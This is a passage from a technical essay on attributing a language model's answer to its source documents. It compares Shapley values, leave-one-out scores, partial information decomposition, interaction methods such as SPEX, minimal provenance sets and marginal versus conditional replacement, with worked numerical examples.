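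In the complementarity test, each document supplied a different half of the answer, and every method correctly identified both documents. The result is less reassuring because the printed response says only that a magical loom "performs two functions", without naming either. If that is the whole response, the scores measure the documents' influence on a sentence that contains neither half of the answer.

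Nematov and colleagues add that the two documents' individual values are not enough to determine whether they are duplicates or complements. The same is true of their Shapley values. Two documents that both state a 6-unit fact score 3 each, and so do two documents that state separate 3-unit facts. Comparing the value of the pair with the value of each document alone distinguishes the two cases. Both pairs are worth 6 together, but each duplicate is worth 6 alone and each complement is worth 3. Averaging discards this information, which interaction terms are designed to keep.

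The synergy test used two-step questions, such as one about the salary of the most popular actor on a fictional planet. One document named the actor, Lyra Vael, and another gave her salary. All the methods scored the salary document higher, whichever document came first, and the same pattern held on average across the questions for all three models. Nematov and colleagues say an ideal method would give both documents high scores, since the model needs the actor's name to know whose salary to report.

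If neither document had any value without the other, the Shapley formula would split their joint value equally. The unequal scores mean that the salary document was worth more by itself, and the fixed response probably explains part of this. The response names Lyra Vael before it states the salary, and the program supplies the earlier words of the response at each step. The model therefore already has the name when it reaches the salary, even in a run without the first document. The salary document also contains the name, so the document that identifies the actor adds little. Its low score accurately reflects how much it supports the words of the response, but understates how much the reasoning depends on it.

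### MaxShapley

MaxShapley avoids running the model on subsets by using the value function mentioned with the bridge example. A language model rates how well each source supports each key point of the answer, from 0 for no support to 1 for complete support. A subset's score on a key point is the highest rating among its sources, and its value is the average of these scores over all key points.

For one key point, sort the m sources from the lowest rating to the highest, so that r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_m, and set r₀ = 0. The exact Shapley value of the source in position j is

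r₁/m + (r₂ − r₁)/(m − 1) + … + (r_j − r_{j−1})/(m − j + 1).

In the general form of the layer argument, all sources equally split the value up to the lowest rating, all but the lowest-rated source split the next layer, and so on. Because Shapley values are additive, averaging the results over the key points gives the final scores. Suppose the model rates A and B at 1 and E at 0.3 for the opening year, and C at 1 for the designer, with every other rating at 0. For the opening year, A, B and E equally split 0.3, and A and B equally split the other 0.7. Averaged over the two key points, A and B score 0.225 each, E scores 0.05 and C scores 0.5. This takes ten ratings, one for each of the five documents on each key point, and the model doesn't have to rate subsets separately.

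The MaxShapley paper compares its method with the full Shapley calculation, in which a judge model grades a new answer for every subset of the sources. The comparison used about 100 questions from each of three datasets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and MS MARCO, with six sources per question. Two annotators marked which sources were relevant. With GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley agreed with the annotators about as well as the full calculation did, but the full calculation used at least 12 times as many tokens.

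MaxShapley uses fewer tokens than KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression on a sample of subsets, but the size of the reduction depends on the dataset and the measure of accuracy. The headline claim is that it uses up to nine times fewer tokens at the same accuracy. To match MaxShapley's rank correlation with the full calculation, KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but only four times as many on MS MARCO, where MaxShapley's correlation was moderate instead of strong. To match MaxShapley's agreement with the annotators on MuSiQue, KernelSHAP needed at least 15 times as many. All these figures are for a version of KernelSHAP that writes and grades a new answer for each subset, so they are weak evidence of how many tokens MaxShapley would save over methods that score a fixed response.

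Agreement with the full calculation is also an imperfect measure of quality. For HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the judge in that calculation could see the correct answer. Its grades also depended on wording. In one case, adding an irrelevant source changed only the phrasing of the model's answer, but the grade rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and the irrelevant source would get credit for that rise. MaxShapley agreed with the annotators better than the full calculation did on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and the MaxShapley paper gives this sensitivity to wording as a likely reason. MaxShapley rates one source against one key point at a time, so it doesn't need to grade so many slightly different answers.

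The more basic limitation is that MaxShapley doesn't test what influenced the model that wrote the answer. Its ratings depend only on the finished answer and the sources. If the model gave the opening year from memory, A and B would get the same scores as if it had read the year in either of them. If the model misread a document and stated something false as a result, that document could score zero even though it caused the error. MaxShapley uses Shapley's arithmetic to divide credit for supporting the answer, which is corroborative attribution. That may be enough for a payment scheme, but it won't help a developer find out why the model made a mistake.

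### Fair division and importance

The case for sharing credit is strongest when there is credit to divide, as when A and B both supply the opening year and neither deserves more of the credit. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while Shapley values give them equal scores and distribute the whole amount. If B's publisher reprints the year from A, A's Shapley value falls from 5 to 8/3, rather than to zero as it would under leave-one-out.

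But the publisher of A can also gain by copying it. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example in which two sellers with identical data each get half the payment. If one of them lists a second copy, that seller's share rises to two-thirds and the other's falls to one-third. The total payment stays the same because the copy adds no information. The paper concludes that Shapley fairness is inadequate for goods that anyone can replicate freely. In the bridge example, a second copy of A would raise its publisher's total from 2.67 to 3.67 and lower the totals for B and E.

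Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* for value functions with diminishing returns, where a source never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, as in the bridge example. They found that copying raises the copier's total Shapley value, up to what the source would be worth alone, which for A is 6. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value both resist this manipulation. The Banzhaf value averages a source's marginal contributions with equal weight on every subset of the other sources. A's Banzhaf value is 2.5. With one extra copy, the two copies score 1.25 each, so the publisher gains nothing, and a third copy lowers the total to about 1.9. However, the Banzhaf value is not efficient, since the values in the original example add up to 9.5 rather than 10.

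Their analysis assumes that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original. This seems roughly true of language models. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Koopman, 2026) reports that earlier studies found that duplicating a passage word for word does not significantly change whether the answer is correct, though it does change which sources the model attributes the answer to.

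The MaxShapley paper suggests a variant that pays extra for corroboration, so that a second source supporting a key point adds some value of its own. It cautions that this makes sense only for independent sources. The payer would first have to identify syndicated articles and light rewrites, which would otherwise earn extra for repeating the same content.

A fair share is also different from a measure of importance. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a share doesn't measure importance just because it satisfies the Shapley axioms. They wrote about the input variables of prediction models, but most of the argument also applies to documents.

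Kumar and colleagues also argue that additivity restricts the scores more than it appears to. They describe a rule that gives nothing to sources that never matter and divides the total equally among the rest. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy condition. In the bridge example it would give A, B, C and E 2.5 each, so a vague hint would count as much as the only source for the designer. Additivity excludes this rule, but they object that the sum of two value functions usually has no clear meaning. This objection is weaker for language models. When v is a log-probability, the sum of the value functions for two statements is the value function for both statements together, so it seems reasonable to want the scores to add up in the same way.

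Their other objections are harder to answer. The scores depend on which inputs count as separate sources. When only A and E compete over the opening year, E scores 1 because it joins first in half of the orders. Adding B lowers E's score to 2/3, although E's text and the answer stay the same. Splitting a document into sentences or merging two pages from one website can have similar effects, and the axioms don't determine which units are right.

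A Shapley value also doesn't predict the result of any particular change. A's score is 8/3, but adding A to a set of documents raises the value by 6, 4 or 0, depending on which documents are already there. Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging over all these comparisons gives a sensible summary, because people usually care about some comparisons more than others. They borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people tend to cite the temperature as the explanation, since neither mutation was necessary. Shapley values would instead divide the credit among the temperature and the two mutations.

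In the bridge example, this preference would favour C, the only indispensable document. Whether that is the better explanation depends on its purpose. A developer deciding whether to delete A needs its leave-one-out score. A search company dividing a fixed payment among publishers needs shares that add up to the total, and the axioms are a good reason to use Shapley values there, provided the company can keep publishers from submitting the same page twice.

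## Separating unique, shared and joint contributions

Two documents can have the same Shapley values whether they state the same fact, state separate facts, or are partners, which help only in combination. In each row below, the two documents together raise the value of a response by 6.

| Relation | Value of either document alone | Value of both | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out score of each |
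|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Separate facts | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Partners | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The leave-one-out scores differ between the rows but are still ambiguous, because an irrelevant document also scores 0 and the only source of a 6-unit fact also scores 6.

### Mutual information and its parts

The *mutual information* between a source X and a response Y, written I(Y; X), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The *conditional mutual information* I(Y; X₁ | X₂) is the average further reduction from learning X₁ after X₂ is known. Both are averages over many prompts, so X₁ and X₂ stand for two documents whose contents vary from prompt to prompt.

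Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate what these quantities leave out with two pairs of letters. One pair consists of an encrypted message and the key to it, and neither letter is any use alone. In the other pair, both letters contain the same plain message. *Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, describes such differences by dividing the information in two sources into four parts:

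I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. The duplicate letters are redundant, and the encrypted message and its key are synergistic. Two identities connect the parts to ordinary mutual information:

I(Y; X₁) = unique to X₁ + redundant

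I(Y; X₁ | X₂) = unique to X₁ + synergistic.

For someone who already knows X₂, the redundant part of X₁ is no longer news, but the synergistic part becomes usable.

### What leave-one-out measures on average

For a prompt with two sources, the leave-one-out score of X₁ is

log p(y | x₁, x₂) − log p(y | x₂),

with the question present in both terms. Now average this over many prompts and their responses. The average of −log p(y | x₂) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X₂, written H(Y | X₂). The average of −log p(y | x₁, x₂) is the uncertainty that remains after learning both. Therefore

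average leave-one-out score = H(Y | X₂) − H(Y | X₁, X₂) = I(Y; X₁ | X₂).

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses the same expression to measure how much one speaker influences another. With more than two sources, X₂ stands for all the sources except the one being measured, taken together. The second identity above shows that leave-one-out combines unique information with synergy and omits redundant information.

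The equality holds only if the model's probabilities are the true ones, both with X₁ and without it. Otherwise,

average leave-one-out score = I(Y; X₁ | X₂) + error without X₁ − error with X₁,

where each error is the average divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones and is never negative. If we sample the responses from the model itself, its probabilities for the full prompt are the true ones by definition, and the last term is zero. The error without X₁ usually remains. The true p(y | x₂) is an average over everything the missing document might have contained, but a model whose prompt lacks the document may simply answer that it doesn't know. For sampled responses, the average leave-one-out score is therefore at least as large as the conditional mutual information, and possibly much larger.

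Two one-bit examples show the extremes of shared and joint contributions. First, let Y be the result of a fair coin toss, and let X₁ and X₂ each contain that result. If one source is removed, an ideal model can still predict Y with probability 1 from the other, so both leave-one-out scores are 0, although the sources together supply 1 bit. Now let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin tosses, and let Y indicate whether they differ (exclusive-or). The model gives the right answer a probability of 1 with both sources but can do no better than 1/2 with one, so both leave-one-out scores are 1 bit, although the sources together supply only 1 bit. In both cases, each source has a Shapley value of half a bit.

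### Defining unique information

For two sources, ablations give the average information in each source alone and in both together. These three averages don't determine the decomposition, which has four parts. They fix the difference between redundancy and synergy, but not the amount of either.

For example, suppose Y consists of two independent bits. In one arrangement, X₁ contains the first bit and X₂ the second. In another, both sources contain the first bit, and the second bit is the exclusive-or of two further bits, one in each source. In both arrangements, each source alone gives 1 bit of information about Y, and adding the other source gives 1 more, for a total of 2. These averages are therefore the same whether the sources provide two separate facts or one duplicated fact and one that can only be inferred from both sources together.

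Some further definition is necessary, and a widely used one comes from Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*. They start from decisions. X₁ has unique information about Y if there is some bet on Y in which a person who observes X₁ would earn more on average than a person who observes X₂. Whether such a bet exists depends on how each source relates to Y, but not on how the sources relate to each other. They therefore define

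unique to X₁ = the minimum of I_Q(Y; X₁ | X₂) over all joint distributions Q in which the pair (Y, X₁) and the pair (Y, X₂) each keep their original distribution.

Taking the minimum removes the synergy from the conditional mutual information. In the exclusive-or case, each source alone is unrelated to Y, so one permitted Q makes all three variables independent. The conditional mutual information is 0 under that Q, so the unique information is 0 and the whole bit is synergistic. By this measure, the two-bit arrangement with separate facts has two unique bits, and the other has one redundant bit and one synergistic bit.

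Other definitions give different answers. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus, partly because several properties that researchers want are incompatible. Williams and Beer's original measure assigns one bit of redundancy even to the arrangement with separate facts, where the sources are independent.

The problem gets worse with more sources, because the number of parts grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four. Some of these parts are mixed terms, such as information available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together. The measure that Bertschinger and colleagues propose does not extend to three sources within this scheme, because a property it satisfies would force some parts to be negative. It can still compare one source with all the others taken together. In that comparison, adding another source never raises the first source's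 unique information, but its leave-one-out score can rise when a source that complements it is added to the prompt.

### Measurements on essays and reasoning

Goodall and colleagues applied a decomposition to 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises. They used Llama 3.2-3B to compute the probability of each claim with and without its premises. On average, the premises had 0.63 bits per token of redundant information, 0.32 of synergistic information, and 0.20 and 0.19 of unique information.

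These figures depend heavily on how redundancy is defined. Goodall and colleagues set it equal to the smaller of the two premises' individual contributions, which treats equal amounts of information as the same information. In the arrangement with separate facts, this rule would give one redundant and one synergistic bit, so some of the synergy in the essays may be misclassified unique information. Although they write that the premises jointly provided more information than the sum of their individual contributions, their measure of that difference averaged −0.34, so on average the premises overlapped more than they complemented each other. The figure fell to −0.87 for claims with three premises and −1.41 for those with four.

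*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, October 2026) applied the measure from Bertschinger and colleagues to the steps that models write while solving mathematical problems. A single solution isn't enough to estimate a distribution, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one up to 50 times with different numbers but the same sequence of steps. A small language model converted the earlier steps, the current step and the final answer into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted each set of vectors into 10 groups. The researchers estimated the joint distribution by counting how often the groups occurred together. They call a step repetitive if its redundant information exceeds both its unique and its synergistic information by a set factor, 1.25 in their worked examples.

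On PRMBench, a dataset in which annotators marked redundant steps, the method classified 61.91% of steps correctly, 13.53 percentage points more than a method based on information gain and 10.31 more than one based on text similarity. The estimates are probably rough, because 50 samples have to cover 1,000 possible combinations of groups.

The number of repetitive steps also correlated with the length of the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Longer reasoning contains more steps that could count as repetitive, which explains part of the correlation. In a further experiment, training a model on less repetitive solutions shortened its reasoning without much change in accuracy, but those solutions were probably shorter too, so this result has the same problem. The method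 measures how much the contents of the steps overlap. It doesn't delete steps or measure how much each one influenced the answer.

### Interactions within one prompt

Someone explaining a single answer has one set of documents and one response, so there is no distribution to decompose. But we can still compare a pair of sources with its members:

interaction of A and B = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(no sources).

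In the bridge example, the interaction between A and B is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6, because the second statement of the year adds nothing. For A and C it is 10 − 6 − 4 + 0 = 0, because they supply separate facts. For A and E it is −2, because E's hint is worth 2 alone but adds nothing once A is present. In the earlier variation where C works only together with a sixth document, their interaction is +4. The three relations in the opening table have different interactions, −6 for the copies, 0 for the separate facts and +6 for the partners.

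*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) points out that a negative interaction doesn't prove redundancy. For example, a notice stating that the encyclopedia's date is wrong might have a value of 0 alone but lower the value from 6 to 1 when added to A. The interaction is then 1 − 6 − 0 + 0 = −5, nearly as negative as for A and B, although the notice contradicts A. The paper therefore tests for redundancy separately, by checking that each source is nearly sufficient alone and that the pair does neither much better nor much worse than the stronger source. A and B pass this test, unlike A and the notice.

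An interaction of zero is ambiguous too, because overlap on one part of the response can cancel synergy on another. Scoring each statement separately would help reveal such cancellation. The interaction also depends on which other sources are present. If E stays in the prompt throughout, the interaction of A and B is 6 − 6 − 6 + 2 = −4, because E already supplies part of the year.

*Möbius coefficients* extend the calculation to groups of any size. The coefficient of a group S is

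m(S) = the sum, over every subset T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T).

This is the part of the group's value that its smaller subgroups don't account for. Adding up the coefficients of S and all its subgroups gives back v(S). The five bridge documents have 32 subsets, but only eight have a coefficient other than zero:

| Group | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| B | 6 |
| C | 4 |
| E | 2 |
| A and B | −6 |
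| A and E | −2 |
| B and E | −2 |
| A, B and E | 2 |

The coefficients add up to 10, the value of the full prompt. The coefficients for the three pairs subtract their overlaps separately, which removes E's 2 units one time too many. The coefficient for A, B and E together adds those units back, so its positive sign doesn't indicate synergy. The sign of a coefficient is therefore harder to interpret for larger groups than for pairs.

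Both of the earlier scores can be calculated from this table. A source's leave-one-out score is the sum of the coefficients of every group that contains it, which for A is 6 − 6 − 2 + 2 = 0. Its Shapley value is the same sum, but with each coefficient first divided by the number of sources in the group, which for A is 6 − 3 − 1 + 2/3 = 8/3. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives this relationship between the coefficients and the Shapley value. The coefficients contain all the information in the value function, while each score reduces them to one number per source.

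### Recovering interactions from few ablations

A prompt with 100 sentences has about 10³⁰ subsets, so no one can calculate every coefficient directly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle about 20.

SPEX first estimates Fourier coefficients, then converts them. A group's Fourier coefficient measures the difference between the average value of ablations that contain an even number of its members and the average value of those that contain an odd number. Each coefficient is an average over all possible ablations, so small errors in v stay small. A Möbius coefficient instead adds and subtracts many individual values, so their errors accumulate.

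SPEX chooses its ablations in patterns that combine the Fourier coefficients, each of which corresponds to a group of inputs, into a manageable number of sums. Large coefficients are rare, so many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the patterns, and each shift flips that coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which inputs are in the group. A decoding algorithm for error-correcting codes identifies the group from the sequence of signs.

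Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. It predicted the model's output under random ablations up to about 20% more accurately than methods that give each input one score. In one HotpotQA prompt with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences annotators had marked as necessary. In the phrase "never fails to impress", SPEX attributes the positive sentiment to the combination of "never" and "fails", while methods that give each word one score credit the two words separately.

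SPEX still needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by assuming that important groups usually have important subgroups. It runs the model on random ablations and trains an ensemble of small decision trees to predict the results. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, which requires no further model calls, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

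Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% more accurately than a regression with one weight per input. It also found sets of inputs whose removal changed the output more. The experiments used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n ablations for n inputs, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sentences. With the most ablations, SPEX beat the regression only on film reviews.

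The evidence for the assumption about subgroups comes from 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. Dropping one member from an important group left another important group more than 80% of the time. The two models tested classify reviews and match images to captions, so neither generates answers. The good results on HotpotQA suggest that the pattern also holds for that task. The assumption fails completely for exclusive-or, where the pair matters but neither input has any average effect alone. Two documents that are both necessary for an answer are an easier case, because each one raises the average value across random ablations and the trees can detect that effect.

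### Smallest sets that reproduce the answer

Another approach looks for a small set of sources that is enough for the answer, rather than assigning scores. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) calls a part of the input *verifiable provenance* if the same model gives an equivalent answer from that part alone. It is *minimal* if removing any one sentence changes the answer, and *strictly minimal* if no smaller selection from it reproduces the answer.

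The bridge example has two such sets, A with C and B with C. Each set gives the model both the year and the designer, and removing either document from a set loses one of them. C and E together are insufficient because E gives only the decade. C belongs to both sets, A and B to one each, and D and E to neither. The sets therefore show that C is essential and, unlike leave-one-out scores, that A and B can replace each other.

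Lin and colleagues developed BLIP partly for journalists who were extracting the names of police officers from long case files. BLIP divides the text into blocks, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and searches for a short run of top-ranked blocks that reproduces the answer. It then deletes sentences, singly or in batches that double in size, until no single sentence can be removed without losing the answer. Deleting sentences one at a time from the full text would also work, but on documents of about 9,000 tokens it took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question, whereas BLIP's cost was comparable to the question's.

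The sets that BLIP returns always reproduce the answer, because the method checks that they do. When Lin and colleagues asked three models to list the sentences their answers were based on, those sentences reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. The top 10% of the text by relevance reproduced the answer in at most 78% of cases.

A minimal set can still be larger than necessary. Suppose a model answers correctly from sentence 1 alone or from sentences 1, 2 and 3, but not from any two of them. Deleting one sentence at a time can't reduce the larger set to the smaller one, because the model fails at every intermediate step. This can't happen if adding text to a sufficient set never changes the answer. In tests on three datasets, an average of 88% to 94% of randomly chosen larger sets preserved the answer, depending on the model.

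Lin and colleagues also claim that a weaker condition is enough to prevent the problem, which is that any sufficient set can grow into the full text one sentence at a time without losing the answer. This condition is not enough, because the set can grow by a different route. If we can add sentence 4 to sentence 1, and then add sentence 2, without losing the answer, the condition holds even though sentences 1, 2 and 3 remain stuck as a minimal set.

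BLIP can also search for several minimal sets, which is useful when one of them is misleading. For example, if the question is when a paper appeared, an unrelated entry in its bibliography may happen to contain the same year. The search repeatedly splits the text in half and continues in each half that reproduces the answer, so it suits evidence repeated in separate places. If the bridge documents were in order from A to E, it would return only one of the two sets, because both contain C.

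A set that reproduces the answer may also fail to justify it. A model asked for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 can give the same answer from the number 3 alone. If the model remembers the opening year and the designer from training, it needs no documents, so the minimal set is empty no matter how clearly A, B and C state the facts.

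## Conditional and marginal replacement of missing inputs

To calculate v(S) for a language model, a program can delete documents from the prompt. Researchers developed many attribution scores for models that need every input. A credit-scoring model that expects ten numbers can't run on nine, so a program has to replace any missing number. It usually draws the replacement from a *reference distribution*, such as the values of that input in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based methods.

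Let x be the observed input, x_S the values we keep, and f the model. A *fixed baseline* replaces the missing values with those of one chosen reference input b, such as all zeros or an average case:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest).

The *marginal expectation* averages over replacements from many examples, without regard to the values we keep:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The *conditional expectation* averages only over examples that match the values we keep:

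v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The marginal and conditional forms agree when the inputs are independent of one another and generally differ otherwise. Some papers call the marginal form interventional or off-manifold, and the conditional form observational or on-manifold. "Marginal" here is unrelated to marginal contributions.

A fixed baseline needs just one model call per subset, but the scores then describe only a comparison with that baseline. This restriction can be useful. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with a baseline of the same age, so that only things the applicant can change receive credit or blame. When no single baseline is an obvious choice, averaging the scores over many baselines from the data gives the marginal form.

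The marginal form also depends on how the program draws several missing values. It normally takes them all from the same example, which preserves the relations among them. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs that are both 1 in half of the examples and both 0 in the rest. Its average output is 0.5 if the program draws the two inputs together, but 0.25 if it draws them independently.

### A model that ignores one of its inputs

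A model with two inputs shows how much the choice between conditional and marginal replacement matters. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the output equals the first input and does not depend on the second. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two agree with probability q. We observe the inputs (1, 1), so the output is 1.

| Values we keep | Fixed baseline (0, 0) | Marginal expectation | Conditional expectation |
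|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | q |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two expectations differ only when x₂ is the only input we keep. The marginal expectation draws x₁ from all the examples, where it is 1 half of the time. The conditional expectation draws x₁ only from the examples in which x₂ is 1, where it is 1 with probability q.

With two inputs, a Shapley value is the average of what an input adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second. Under marginal replacement,

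φ₁ = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

φ₂ = ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.

Under conditional replacement,

φ₁ = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − q)] = (1.5 − q)/2

φ₂ = ½ × [(q − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = (q − 0.5)/2.

The leave-one-out score of x₁ is the value of both inputs minus the value of x₂ alone. The score is 0.5 under marginal replacement and 1 − q under conditional replacement.

| Replacement | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ | Leave-one-out score of x₁ | Leave-one-out score of x₂ |
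|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal, any q | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional, q = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional, q = 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Conditional, q = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning therefore gives credit to an input the model ignores and shrinks the leave-one-out score of the input the model uses. Both effects occur because x₂ mostly reveals the value of x₁. At q = 1, the two inputs score like two documents that state the same fact. If the inputs usually disagree, the ignored input gets a negative score. At q = 0.1, its score is −0.2, because seeing that x₂ is 1 makes it likely that x₁ is 0.

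The same could happen with documents in a prompt. In the bridge example without B, deleting A causes a drop of 4 units. A program could instead replace A with another page that a search for the Harlow Bridge might return. That page may well state the opening year too, in which case A's score would be smaller.

A positive score for x₂ doesn't violate the dummy condition, because knowing x₂ changes v from 0.5 to q. We therefore can't use the Shapley axioms to choose a value function.

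### The case for marginal replacement

In 2017 Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a popular program for explaining predictions with Shapley values. They defined v by the conditional expectation but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that v should be defined by the marginal expectation.

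Their argument separates the properties of a person or object from the numbers that a program passes to the model. In the world, age may affect blood pressure, or something else may affect both. For the model, the numbers are the causes and the output is the effect, and we can change one number while leaving the others alone. To find the effect of setting some of them, we fix those and let the rest vary as they usually do. In the notation that Judea Pearl developed for interventions,

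E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

and the right-hand side is the marginal expectation. The equation holds whatever the causal relations among the properties in the world, so nobody needs to know them. In the two-input example, setting x₂ to 1 does nothing to the output, so the value of x₂ alone stays at 0.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections to conditioning. They fitted a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements. The model used only three, but the other seven still received conditional scores. Someone checking that a model ignores a sensitive attribute could wrongly conclude from such a score that the model uses it.

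Conditional replacement can make Shapley values uninformative when data are sparse. If every input value in the example being explained is unique in the data, keeping any one of them leaves that example as the only match. The first input added therefore gets all the credit, and since each input comes first equally often, they all get equal Shapley values whatever the model does with them. Counting nearby values as matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close a value must be to count.

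Their claim that conditional scores also fail to add up when two models are added is weaker. Their example scores each model using only the input it refers to, but scores the sum of the models using both inputs. If we use both inputs throughout, the conditional scores in the example do add up.

### The case for conditional replacement

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, accept the conditional expectation as the definition and treat the marginal one as a poor approximation. They compared KernelSHAP, which uses marginal replacement, with versions that estimate the conditional distribution. For a linear model of three normally distributed inputs, KernelSHAP had the largest errors once the correlation exceeded 0.05. For a non-linear model of ten inputs from a skewed distribution, its average error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for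 the best alternative.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models with correlated inputs and found marginal replacement more accurate than conditional replacement. They defined an input's correct score as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its average, which for a linear model is exactly the marginal Shapley value. Aas and colleagues instead measured errors from the conditional Shapley value. Each group tested how well a program computes the definition the group had already chosen, so neither set of experiments can show which definition is better.

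A more direct objection to marginal replacement is that it can combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 12 and a driving licence. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that a model's output on such combinations is uninformative because its training did not constrain how it handles them.

One experiment compared marginal and conditional replacement on synthetic data in which the right explanation is known. Each example had 20 numbers that were noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of the examples, the first five numbers were noisy readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect outliers with perfect accuracy, and an explanation counted as correct if those five numbers had the five highest Shapley values. Marginal replacement gave wrong explanations for a quarter of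 the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

This is better evidence than the linear experiments because the right answer comes from how the researchers made the outliers, not from either formula. Marginal replacement failed because it filled the comparison with new outliers. A splice of two normal examples often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which makes it an outlier, so the model flagged it correctly.

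Frye and colleagues also show that marginal scores can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Averaged over the data, the marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero in the second version, while the conditional values were nearly the same for both.

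The two-input example has the same structure when q = 1. A model that copies x₁ and a model that copies x₂ then give the same output on every real example. The conditional score is 0.25 for each input in both models. The marginal scores for x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0 in the first model, and 0 and 0.5 in the second.

Conditional scores can give credit to an input the model doesn't use, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider a defect and Frye and colleagues consider a strength. The marginal score of zero for sex is accurate if the question is whether changing the recorded sex would change the prediction, but misleading if the question is whether predictions still differ between men and women through correlated inputs such as occupation. A conditional score detects that difference, but it can't show whether the model uses the recorded sex itself.

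### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional replacement is right in general. Marginal scores are "true to the model" because only inputs that the model uses can receive credit, while conditional scores are "true to the data" because they spread credit over all inputs that carry the relevant information.

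Their first case is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They fitted a linear model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, and set the top ten in each ranking to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was close to certain in advance, because a marginal score in a linear model measures how far the output moves when an input is set to its average, which is the change they tested. The result still illustrates why an applicant should prefer marginal scores, since changing an input that the model ignores does not change its prediction.

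Their second case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They used real measurements of gene activity and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, chosen at random. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. They found more of the 40 genes with conditional scores than with marginal scores, because a gene that the lasso dropped can still get credit through its correlation with one that it kept.

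But an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs, did about as well with marginal scores. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours. If the aim is to learn about the data, it may be easier to choose a suitable model than to change the explanation method.

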